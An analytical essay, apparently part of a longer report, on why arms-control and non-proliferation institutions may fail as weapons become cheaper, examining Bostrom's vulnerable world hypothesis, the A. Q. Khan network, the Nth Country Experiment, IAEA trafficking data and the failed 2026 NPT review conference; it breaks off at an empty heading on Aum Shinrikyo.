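# Why arms-control and non-proliferation institutions may fail as the means of large-scale harm become widely available

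## What arms control assumes, and why cheaper weapons might defeat it

Arms control means agreed limits on developing, holding or using weapons. Non-proliferation covers efforts to stop weapons, or the means of making them, from reaching more actors. Governments built most of the institutions for both during the Cold War and in the years just after it, when the weapons that worried them came from slow, expensive state programmes run from plants that a satellite could photograph. These institutions limited the spread of nuclear weapons better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 states could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and Daase and Kuhn's *The Foundations of Arms Control*, a course text from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, credits the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

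That success is measured by the number of states that have a weapon. Standard definitions also focus on states. Daase and Kuhn, for example, describe non-proliferation as limiting how many states possess a weapon. Small actors (individuals, companies, criminal groups or armed groups without the resources of a state) hardly figured in the design of arms-control institutions. If technology enables small actors to cause comparable harm, institutions that work by pressuring governments may have little influence over the people able to cause it.

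### Four tools and what each one needs

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. New START, which the United States and Russia kept in force until February 2026, capped each side at 700 deployed delivery vehicles, 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers. Daase and Kuhn call arms control a collaboration game, in which every party still has an incentive after signing to cheat or to free-ride on the others' restraint. A treaty therefore depends on parties that can consent to it and that the other parties can hold to account through monitoring and sanctions.

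Inspectorates use inspections, monitoring and declarations to verify that parties keep an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does it for chemical weapons. Inspectors compare what a state has declared with what they find on site, watch facilities through cameras, and test air, water or soil for traces of forbidden work. Even very intrusive verification gives no certainty, but it makes cheating harder. It also depends on activity that inspectors can see and recognise. When a technology is dual-use, meaning it has ordinary civilian uses but can also be used to cause serious harm, an inspector may see everything and still not know what it is for. States dispensed with verification for biological weapons because, according to Daase and Kuhn, nobody could control every state-run and private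 facility that might produce them.

Under export control regimes, supplier states agree on lists of goods and technology that need a licence before sale abroad. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee cover nuclear goods, the Australia Group chemical and biological ones, the Missile Technology Control Regime missiles, and the Wassenaar Arrangement conventional arms and dual-use items. All of them depend on a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine, skill or supplier without which nobody can make the weapon. Nuclear weapons have a very good chokepoint, because fissile material and the means to deliver a weapon are hard to get, and a design is little use without them. The physician John Sotos (2017) points out in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known, yet he counts only two people, the leaders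 of the United States and Russia, as able to end civilisation with nuclear weapons.

Deterrence comes in two forms. Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening the attacker with losses greater than the expected gain. It works only if the attacker has something to lose and the defender can establish who carried out the attack with enough confidence to act, which is called attribution. Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, using measures such as vaccines, filters, hardened software and guarded stockpiles. These measures work even when the defender does not know who the attacker is.

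### How falling costs could undo them

The argument that these tools will fail starts from the fact that a sect or a lone chemist cannot sign a treaty. States therefore have to police small actors at home, and the international system can only require them to do so. Even that requirement came late. Ahlström notes in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a chapter of a 2007 yearbook on armaments, that proliferation to non-state actors was not on the international agenda before September 2001, although the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo had attacked Tokyo with nerve agent in 1995.

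The UN Security Council responded with *Resolution 1540* (2004), which obliges all states to give no support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to adopt and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make or acquire them. The Council also told states to set up domestic controls against proliferation and created a committee, at first for no more than two years, to report on their progress. Chatham House, the London policy institute, explains in a briefing that the Council could impose binding rules because it acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace. No state had to consent. The resolution closes a legal gap, but protection now depends on the police, customs officers and laboratory regulators of every country, including countries that have few of them.

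Next, costs and skill requirements fall, and the number of capable actors grows. Greater destructive power alone does not increase that number. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on what very fast technological progress might bring, the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. Nearly all of that growth was in the arsenals of a few governments. The paper expects fast progress to increase both destructive power and the chance that somebody uses it, but treats these as separate dangers. The argument about small actors concerns the chance of use.

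As more actors become capable of large-scale harm, each of the four conditions weakens. Consent and accountability rest with the state that hosts the attacker instead of with the attacker himself. The chokepoint disappears if the ingredients become common goods or if the scarce input is information. Daase and Kuhn note that emerging technologies are often intangible, so states cannot restrict them as they restrict warheads or missiles. Visibility is lost when a weapon needs only one room and ordinary equipment, because that room looks like any other with the same equipment. Attribution gets harder as the list of suspects grows, and some suspects will not care about punishment.

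The four conditions can partly substitute for one another, so one good chokepoint can make up for much of what the others lack. If terrorists cannot get fissile material, it matters much less that they have signed no treaty and fear no retaliation. A fall in the average cost of making a weapon is therefore weak evidence that arms control will fail. The outcome depends more on how hard it is to get the scarcest input, which may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily pass on in writing. Timing also matters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a world in which small organisations gain capabilities later than large ones do. If the delay is long enough, governments and companies can build a defence before small groups can get the weapon. The argument for failure therefore requires the last scarce input to become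 easy to get before the defence is ready.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that N actors could each carry out an attack, and that each has the same chance p of doing so in a given year. A single actor stays quiet with probability 1 − p. All of them stay quiet with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one attack in the year is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

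With p at one in a thousand, the results run as follows.

| Capable actors | Chance of at least one attack a year | The same, if a control stops 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If ten actors produce an attack about once a century, ten thousand acting at the same rate produce about ten a year. A control that stops 99% of those attempts still leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one attack each year, or about 63% over a decade. Reducing the risk to what ten actors posed with no control at all would require stopping 99.9%. In general, when the number of actors grows a thousandfold, the share of attempts that get through has to shrink a thousandfold to keep the risk constant. The risk can therefore rise even if inspectorates and customs services work as well as they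 ever did.

Sotos published a version of this calculation for weapons that could end technical civilisation. He writes E for the number of people or organisations that hold such a weapon and P for the yearly chance that each one uses it, so civilisation survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey). The median time to the first use is then about 0.7/(E × P) years. On the figures above, that is 70 years for ten actors and less than a month for ten thousand. To roughly estimate E for biotechnology, he counted the authors of papers on genetic techniques. The PubMed database lists about 1.56 million author names on such papers from 2008 to 2015, and about 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers. If each of the 180,000 had a yearly chance of one in ten million, the median would be just under 40 years. Sotos uses the count as a stand-in for people who could exploit a "yet-to-be-described"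 technique, so the result illustrates how a large E shortens the median time and is not evidence that 180,000 people could end civilisation. He also lets defences lower E, because people whose weapon no longer works are no longer counted.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models state behaviour, uses much the same formula. If R is the expected number of undetected attempts at a nuclear weapon over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R), so an R of 0.4 gives about 33%. The formula assumes that states decide independently whether to seek nuclear weapons, and the paper acknowledges that in reality they do not.

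That concession applies to small actors too. One attack may inspire imitators or lead to arrests that break up other plots. If attacks come in clusters, there are more quiet years and the bad years are worse, even if the long-run average is the same.

The assumption that every actor has the same p is more likely to mislead. If ten thousand actors each have a yearly chance of attacking of one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 63%. If one of them is certain to attack and the rest never would, the average is the same but the chance is 100%. Sotos describes such a case, a person who learns the skill in order to use it, and concludes that any spread around the mean probability raises the risk. He is right about differences between actors, but uncertainty about a p that they all share lowers the chance of an attack. If that shared p is equally likely to be one in five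 hundred or zero, the average is one in a thousand, and the chance of an attack from ten thousand actors is about half. It would be nearly certain if p were known to be one in a thousand. Since nobody has measured p for any weapon of this kind, uncertainty about its shared level is a large part of the real situation, and the figures over 99.9% in the table imply much more certainty than anyone can justify.

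An older objection is that people with the skill rarely have the motive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* observes that a group seeking mass death would have trouble recruiting able scientists, because most people do not want to cause death and destruction. In the formula, this means that N and p are not independent. If a technology spreads to a thousand times as many people, but they are a thousand times less inclined to misuse it, the risk stays about the same. Years of training and a career to lose may screen out many would-be killers.

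Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answered this objection in a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He cites evidence that many terrorists are at least relatively well educated. He also argues that most individual attackers are disturbed people whose behaviour is hard to predict, and that the unskilled among them might have gained the most from AI that made mass killing easier. The second point is stronger. If training does the screening, a tool that supplies the training removes the screen, and p for the newly capable rises towards its level in the general population. How far it rises depends on uplift, the increase in what a person can accomplish with a tool such as an AI model. Uplift has to be measured because it cannot be derived from the arithmetic.

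### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known general statement of the problem is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (mixed in their effects). None has been black, which would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

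To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of physics. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but turning the idea into a bomb took fissile material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. In this scenario, Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If a government bans nuclear physics, the physicists it dismisses wonder why, and some of them work it out. Foreign scientists make the same discovery independently. Confiscating the world's glass is slow and misses a lot of it, and in the meantime extortionists, nihilists and people who are merely curious destroy one city after another. The world avoided this "easy nukes" history because of a fact about physics, not because of any treaty, and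 Bostrom writes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, the world will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for roughly the present state of the world, which has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a strongly condemned act virtually impossible. There is no dependable mechanism for solving global problems when vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts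 over a decade.

A technology can cross the line by being very easy to use or by being very destructive. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to make their weapon. In a world where such teams could make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they could make a disease agent that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, which is close to the bottom of the table above.

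Bostrom then considers the usual remedies and finds each of them partial. Restricting materials works against some threats, but not where the ingredients are already widely available. Deterrence fails against the residual, who would attack even if they were sure to be caught. Reducing the number of people with murderous motives helps less than one would expect. Bostrom suggests that halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one willing user or several hundred to devastate civilisation. If the number needed could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing users changes the outcome only if the number needed falls in the narrow range between the old total and the new one.

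He thinks this leaves preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt, together with global governance strong enough to make every state do that policing. To show how far this might go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck device with cameras and microphones, software reviews the feeds, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. On this reasoning, even one state opting out would be unacceptable. Waiting until the danger is plain would be risky, because states might have only days or hours, too little time to set up the surveillance or reach the agreements.

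Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He also says that he devotes almost none of the paper to the dangers of surveillance and world government. That is a large omission, because the paper's remedies could themselves go catastrophically wrong, as he recognises when he mentions a world government falling into the hands of a pernicious ideology.

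### Hanson's doubts and Nielsen's continuum

The economist Robin Hanson criticized this omission when Bostrom first released the paper in 2018. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he argues that anyone looking for new advantages of stronger governance should look as hard for new drawbacks. He cites the legal maxim that bad cases make bad law. An extreme scenario that favors more governance has to be weighed against equally extreme scenarios that favor less, and Hanson doubts that anyone can do this well. He adds that existing institutions seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly.

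Hanson also doubts a claim made by many people in the technology industry, that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, aircraft or code. He had yet to see a data series that showed this for any of these harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality over history. The index climbs steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and the nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

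This is good evidence against the claim that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable for decades. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose claim concerns a threshold. In his alternative history, deaths caused by small actors would have stayed flat until the week someone first used a battery to make a nuclear weapon. Sandberg's point about support teams suggests tracking how many people an attack requires. A large team is itself a chokepoint, because it costs money, leaves traces and includes more people who might talk. A technology that let five people do the work of five hundred would matter long before its effects appeared in casualty data.

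This defense of Bostrom means that even a peaceful past cannot count for much against him. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, asks whether "recipes for ruin" exist: simple, cheap, immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern. He uses the name Friendly World Hypothesis for a rough converse of Bostrom's, that any such capability is extremely unlikely to turn up, even in a world governed as loosely as ours. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the ordinary way. Someone could refute the friendly one by inventing such a recipe and using it, but even that would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen thinks people can still judge how plausible each hypothesis is from what they know. Fire, pandemics and nuclear explosions were all hard to foresee before anyone understood them,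 and Admiral William Leahy, who was experienced with explosives, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Nielsen regards the two hypotheses as positions with a continuum between them. For thinking about institutions, though, the most useful part of his notes is a separate point about what makes a recipe for ruin possible. He once assumed that physics and the existing level of technology determine whether such recipes exist, but he came to think that contingent facts about the world matter too. Whether a molecule starts a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters, and fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire-retardant materials, a fire brigade and building laws. A society's own defences and rules therefore help determine whether it lives in a vulnerable world. This makes deterrence by denial look more promising than it does in Bostrom's paper, where he welcomes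 protective technology but does not see it as a general solution.

Nielsen is wary of surveillance but does not dismiss it. He proposes research into what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect preparations for a catastrophe while strongly guaranteeing liberty and privacy. He sees obvious room for improvement because most existing systems developed with little outside oversight, but he admits that he has no design to offer.

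### The rival explanation

A simpler explanation than technology for the trouble arms control is in is that the major powers have fallen out, and that institutions which depend on their cooperation would be failing whatever weapons cost. Mely Caballero-Anthony makes this argument in *A World Rearmed*, a June 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. New START, the last binding nuclear agreement between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals without formal limits for the first time in over fifty years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had by then ended what remained of the dialogue between the two governments. China's arsenal has roughly doubled in five years. The United States wants China in any successor treaty, and Russia wants Britain and France in it. The 2026 conference to review the NPT ended without agreement.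 Daase and Kuhn similarly argue that the future of arms control will in all likelihood depend on some political accommodation between Russia, China and the United States.

The lapse of New START fits the rivalry explanation very well. The treaty lapsed even though every technological condition it needed still held. Intercontinental missiles had not become cheap in the preceding years, and no small actor had come close to having one. But rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because rivals sometimes cooperate to stop weapons from spreading to others. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the NPT in the 1960s, during the Cold War, because each preferred a world with few nuclear states.

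The two explanations, diffusion and rivalry, also overlap. Caballero-Anthony lists AI, cyber operations and space among the fields that existing treaties were never designed to address. In one of Bostrom's categories of vulnerability, the danger comes from powerful states with strong incentives to strike first rather than from lone attackers. Rivalry can also undermine the remedy for diffusion. If states must police small actors at home, they need some way to check that their neighbours are doing the same, but Daase and Kuhn describe a paradox: states accept intrusive verification where they already trust each other and refuse it where mistrust makes it most necessary.

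Two counterfactual questions help to explain why a particular control failed. Would it have survived if the major powers had been on good terms? Would it have survived if the weapon had stayed expensive and hard to make? If the answer is yes only to the first question, rivalry caused the failure. If it is yes only to the second, technology did. If it is no to both, the fault probably lies in how governments designed or ran the control. If it is yes to both, the failure required both rivalry and cheap technology.

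## The Khan network and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a good first case for those two questions. No other weapon has such old and elaborate controls, yet from the late 1980s until 2003 a trading network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold the means of making nuclear weapons to at least three governments.

### The bargain and the bookkeeping

The NPT came into force in 1970 as a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Johnson (2013) sets out its terms in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*. Five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states and agree to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for keeping the right to civilian nuclear technology. The terms are unequal because the five do not have to accept the inspections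 that bind the rest. The United States and the Soviet Union kept control of the negotiations by submitting identical drafts and then a joint one. India refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some people want to copy for AI, checks that the states without weapons keep their side. Much of its work, known as safeguards, resembles auditing. Each state reports how much nuclear material its plants hold and every change in that amount. From time to time the operator measures the whole stock, inspectors check the measurements, and the agency calculates what is missing:

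material unaccounted for = (opening stock + material in − material out) − closing stock

Inspectors can count the sealed fuel rods in a store, so a missing one is obvious. A plant that processes material in bulk is harder to audit, because some of the material sticks in pipes and filters and every measurement has some error. If a plant handles 1,000 units a year and the total is accurate to within 1%, the accounts can be off by ten units even when nothing has been stolen, so a theft of five units might go unnoticed. Inspectors therefore back up the accounts with seals, cameras and unannounced visits.

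A more basic limit is that accounting tracks only the material a state has declared, so it misses secret uranium in a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it.

The supplier groups address the same gap by making secret plants hard to equip. Governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 with material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Each member government issues its own export licences, and a firm in a country outside the group may not need one.

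### Three physicists and a weapon design

These controls concentrate on material and equipment because design knowledge was never much of a barrier. The best evidence comes from the Nth Country Experiment, a secret American project of the 1960s. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, published newly declassified records on the project.

In spring 1964 the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible nuclear weapon" for an imaginary small country. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use only published literature and unclassified technical help, including computer time. A committee monitored them and communicated with them only in writing, so that no expert could give away a secret through a facial expression.

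The work took about three person-years. Dobson and Selden finished the final draft in December 1966, and their design underwent a "hypothetical test" the following April. They learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore. As Dobson remembered it, James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited their report, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its force would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

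By the project's estimates, producing the plutonium was the largest expense. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build (over half a billion dollars in today's money) and about $10 million a year to run, including pay for several hundred people. The design had needed no more than three people at any time. Fissile material was the main obstacle then, and the National Security Archive judges that access to it is still the most significant barrier. This is why Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario is imaginary.

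Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The three built nothing, and they assumed that their imaginary country had the laboratories and factories to turn drawings into hardware. Frank told audiences that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. The experiment therefore shows that secrecy about design was a weak barrier, but it provides little evidence about the tacit knowledge needed to make a weapon. Selden later thought that a terrorist group could manage it if it was technically able and had "a lot of resources". American officials still consider the design information worth protecting. When they released the report, they blacked out even the list of publications that the physicists had read.

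### What Khan sold

Khan's business threatened the chokepoint itself, because he mainly sold the means of enriching uranium. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that can enrich uranium for power stations or, if run for longer, for weapons. According to openDemocracy, Khan had worked at Urenco, a European consortium that enriched uranium for reactor fuel. The introduction to Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), a talk by the journalist Gordon Corera, identifies him as the mastermind behind the theft of the centrifuge designs that let Pakistan build its arsenal. Many Pakistanis revere him as the father of their bomb.

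Iran, an early customer, received centrifuge drawings and samples in the late 1980s, according to *AQ Khan Redux?*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI. North Korea is believed to have received around two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment in about 2000. Libya bought the most complete package. An expert quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* says it included centrifuge and warhead designs, together with components, that came close to a "turn-key" enrichment system.

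Investigators never established the full list of Khan's sales. Laufer (2005), in a chronology for the Carnegie Endowment, writes that the complete extent of his dealings is unknown. Two years later, a dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, summarised by the Independent Institute, still left open whether Iran and North Korea had bought the weapon designs that Khan sold to Libya. It adds that he apparently offered the designs to Iraq as well.

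Workshops in Europe and Southeast Asia made many of the network's components for Iran and Libya, according to a study by the Institute for Science and International Security, a monitoring group in Washington, reported in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The network had no single large factory for inspectors to find. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* describes its use of front companies, false certificates, and routes through several countries that hid where goods came from and where they were going. Thousands of the items were dual-use, so some of the firms may not have known what they were helping to build.

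One shipment shows how the network operated and how it ended. Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, made centrifuge parts, supervised by a network operative whom the workers knew only as Tinner. The parts went to Dubai and then, relabelled "used machinery", left for Libya on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. But the CIA had infiltrated the factory, and American satellites tracked the cargo. In October 2003, Washington ordered the cargo seized as the ship headed through the Suez Canal, according to a press account carried by the security news site OODA Loop. That December, the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi gave up a weapons programme that few people knew he had. Libya's disclosures revealed more of the network's operations and led to the arrest of many of its main figures, including Khan.

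Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* attributes the network's exposure to overreach. Khan took on a customer who wanted nearly everything, which required more factories and freight and involved more people who might talk. Export licensing contributed little to the exposure. The network had been evading the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls for about fifteen years, and American intelligence had penetrated part of it by about 2000, well before anyone stopped a ship.

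### What still required a state

Khan's network was a small actor, but all of its known customers were governments, and their histories suggest why. Libya bought a nearly complete kit and never made a weapon. Iran started with drawings and samples and spent decades developing them. By RUSI's count, it has since produced at least four generations and ten models of centrifuge, and thousands of kilograms of uranium enriched to various levels. Iran added a long-lived corps of engineers, a supply of uranium, protected sites and a government prepared to bear the sanctions, none of which it could have bought from Khan. A private group with Libya's purchases would have needed all of these, or a host government willing to provide them.

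How private the sellers were is also debatable. Khan was a central figure in a state programme and sold technology from it. Robert Nelson, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the North Korean deal as Pakistan itself trading nuclear technology for ballistic missile technology. If he is right, part of what looks like a criminal market was ordinary foreign policy conducted in secret, and better control of private firms would not have stopped it. The Libyan order, with its foreign workshops, middlemen and false labels, looks much more like a business.

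Good relations between the major powers probably would not have saved the export controls, since the network traded throughout the 1990s, when Washington and Moscow got on better than they had for decades. This is less clear for the 1980s, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan and had reason not to press it too hard. The spread of technology explains more of the failure. Khan could order precision parts in Malaysia because competent workshops had appeared outside the traditional supplier countries. The controls also had a design flaw. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a broker could make parts in one and relabel them in the other without either government breaking a commitment to the group. Even within Europe, licensing officers judged each sale by documents the buyer supplied.

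RUSI observes that no network quite like Khan's has come to light in the two decades since. That is encouraging, but it may partly be because some states now do their own buying, as a state that can run its own front companies has less need of a middleman. Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?* quotes Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited the International Institute for Strategic Studies dossier, as saying that Iran had built a procurement network at least as large as Khan's. The dossier warned that some of Khan's associates appeared to have escaped the police and could return to the trade after lying low.

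### Making every state responsible

In April 2004, six months after the seizure of the *BBC China*, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges states to prevent proliferation to non-state actors. The resolution fits the Khan case closely. It defines a non-state actor as a person or body acting without a state's lawful authority, so it covers an official who sells his employer's secrets as well as a terrorist. It also requires all states, whether or not they belong to a supplier group, to control exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, the activities for which the network had used Malaysia and Dubai.

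Compliance is high on paper, with more than 180 of the UN's 193 member states having sent the Council's 1540 committee at least one report on their laws. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032. A report can show that a country has a law against brokering nuclear parts, but the committee has no inspectors to find out whether a customs officer in a busy port would question a crate of "used machinery". It matches states that ask for help with states and organisations that offer it, but it cannot punish a government that does little.

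### What smugglers have been caught with

A group that stole or bought finished fissile material could skip enrichment. It would need only the design and engineering skills that the Nth Country physicists partly showed to be within reach. The best public evidence on this danger is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report lost, stolen or smuggled material. Nuclear Engineering International gives the database's totals from 1993 to the end of 2025.

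| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trafficking or malicious use, confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Intent undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| Trafficking or malicious use unlikely or ruled out | 3,147 | 68% |
| All incidents | 4,626 | 100% |

The incidents in the first row average about eleven a year. For 2024, the IAEA (2025) put only three of 147 reports in that category. Reports rose to 236 in 2025, but mostly because states submitted older cases late.

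Little of this material could be used in a nuclear bomb. Only 14% of incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which can injure people and contaminate a street but cannot sustain a chain reaction. When police seized material that could potentially be used in a weapon, they usually found only grams. A few seizures involved kilograms, the last in 1994. Most traffickers were opportunists seeking money, with little planning or technical skill, though a few recent cases involved better-organised groups with criminal records.

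Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material since 1993, about 400 of them in transit. In most of the transit cases, the material is still missing. With some 20 million shipments of radioactive material a year, 400 cases in 33 years is a very low rate. A thief who takes a medical source while looking for scrap metal also poses a different problem from one who wants a bomb.

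The database is limited as evidence about nuclear terrorism because it mostly records attempts that somebody noticed. The IAEA says it does not know how many sales succeeded. The IAEA (2019) also noted signs that some seized material was a sample from a larger unsecured stock, so a smuggler caught with one gram may have access to more. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 states reported anything in 2025. Detection has improved, which should increase the number of recorded incidents, and it seems to have done so for ordinary radioactive sources. But incidents involving nuclear material have declined over the long term, most likely because less of it is going missing.

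### Printers and lasers

Two technologies could weaken the chokepoint. One is additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, which builds a part from a digital file. It would have been useful to Khan because every workshop he hired added a risk of detection, and the CIA got into the network through one of them. A buyer who printed parts at home would need fewer suppliers, and the sensitive item would be a file, which customs officers can't find by searching a container. This would make export controls less effective, along with the kind of intelligence work that ended the network.

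But a printer can only make parts. To produce fissile material, a centrifuge plant needs a great many machines that run reliably for years, uranium to feed them, and people who know how to keep them running. Printed parts would have to be as strong and precise as conventional ones, and the best printers and metal powders are themselves specialised goods that suppliers can license. For now, printing would help a state that already has engineers hide its purchases, but it would do much less for a group without engineers.

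Laser enrichment separates isotopes with finely tuned light instead of centrifuges. A laser plant might be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less power, which would make it harder to spot from a satellite. Well-funded governments and companies have worked on the method since the 1970s and have found it difficult to turn into an industrial process, so amateurs are unlikely to master it soon. If the method does mature, it would first make it easier for governments to hide enrichment plants, since private groups would still lack the specialists and the uranium.

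These judgements concern the steps that remain, and a cheaper version of either technology could change them. The main development to watch for is a method that cuts the number of people needed to produce fissile material from hundreds to a handful. A method that was only smaller or easier to conceal would strain the IAEA and the supplier groups, but its users would still be states.

### The treaty conference of 2026

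The NPT is nevertheless in serious trouble. Its members normally meet every five years to review the treaty, and on 22 May 2026 a four-week conference in New York became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft to the members because he knew they would not agree on it. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason was a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the magazine that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

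The dispute followed the US bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and a wider war that began with American and Israeli air strikes in February 2026. Iran has enriched uranium to near weapons grade. It has not let IAEA inspectors into the bombed sites (AP, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026), and material accounting cannot work unless someone can check the stock.

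Analysts disagree about how much to blame Iran. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a deadlock over one regional issue in all three failures. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks the focus on Iran hides the draft's own shortcomings. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives details that support Wan's view. The five nuclear-weapon states had language removed that called on them to begin disarmament negotiations, and even milder requests for transparency were cut. An AFP report carried by Geo News (2026) adds that the last version no longer expressed concern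 about North Korea's programme or directly called on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START.

Wan's reading is more convincing, because even agreement on Iran would have produced a document with little in it. The draft's weakness also matters for the original bargain. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that states without nuclear weapons accepted their obligations alongside an assurance that the nuclear-armed states would pursue disarmament. If the nuclear-armed states treat disarmament as optional, the others have less reason to accept tighter inspections or spend money on export controls.

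Tension between the great powers does not make such an outcome inevitable. Chatham House notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus at the 1985 conference, even though arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq a few years earlier.

Small actors had nothing to do with the expiry of New START in February 2026, and the disputes at the review conference were also between states. Khan is the only small actor who had any part in those disputes, because his network supplied the drawings and samples from which Iran's centrifuge programme developed. That was almost forty years ago, and the Iranian government has done most of the work since.

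Rivalry between the United States and Russia may make it easier for small actors to obtain nuclear material. After the Cold War, the United States and other donors paid for programmes to secure nuclear sites in Russia and the newly independent states, which Johnson counts among the main diplomatic responses to loose material. The last seizure of a kilogram quantity of nuclear material was in 1994, when much of that work was just beginning. The timing does not prove that the programmes worked, but guarding stocks is the most direct defence against a group that cannot enrich its own uranium. Russia ended most of its nuclear security cooperation with the United States in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. Both countries still guard their own material, but neither can now easily check how well the other does it.

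## Aum Shinrikyo and the Chemical Weapons Convention

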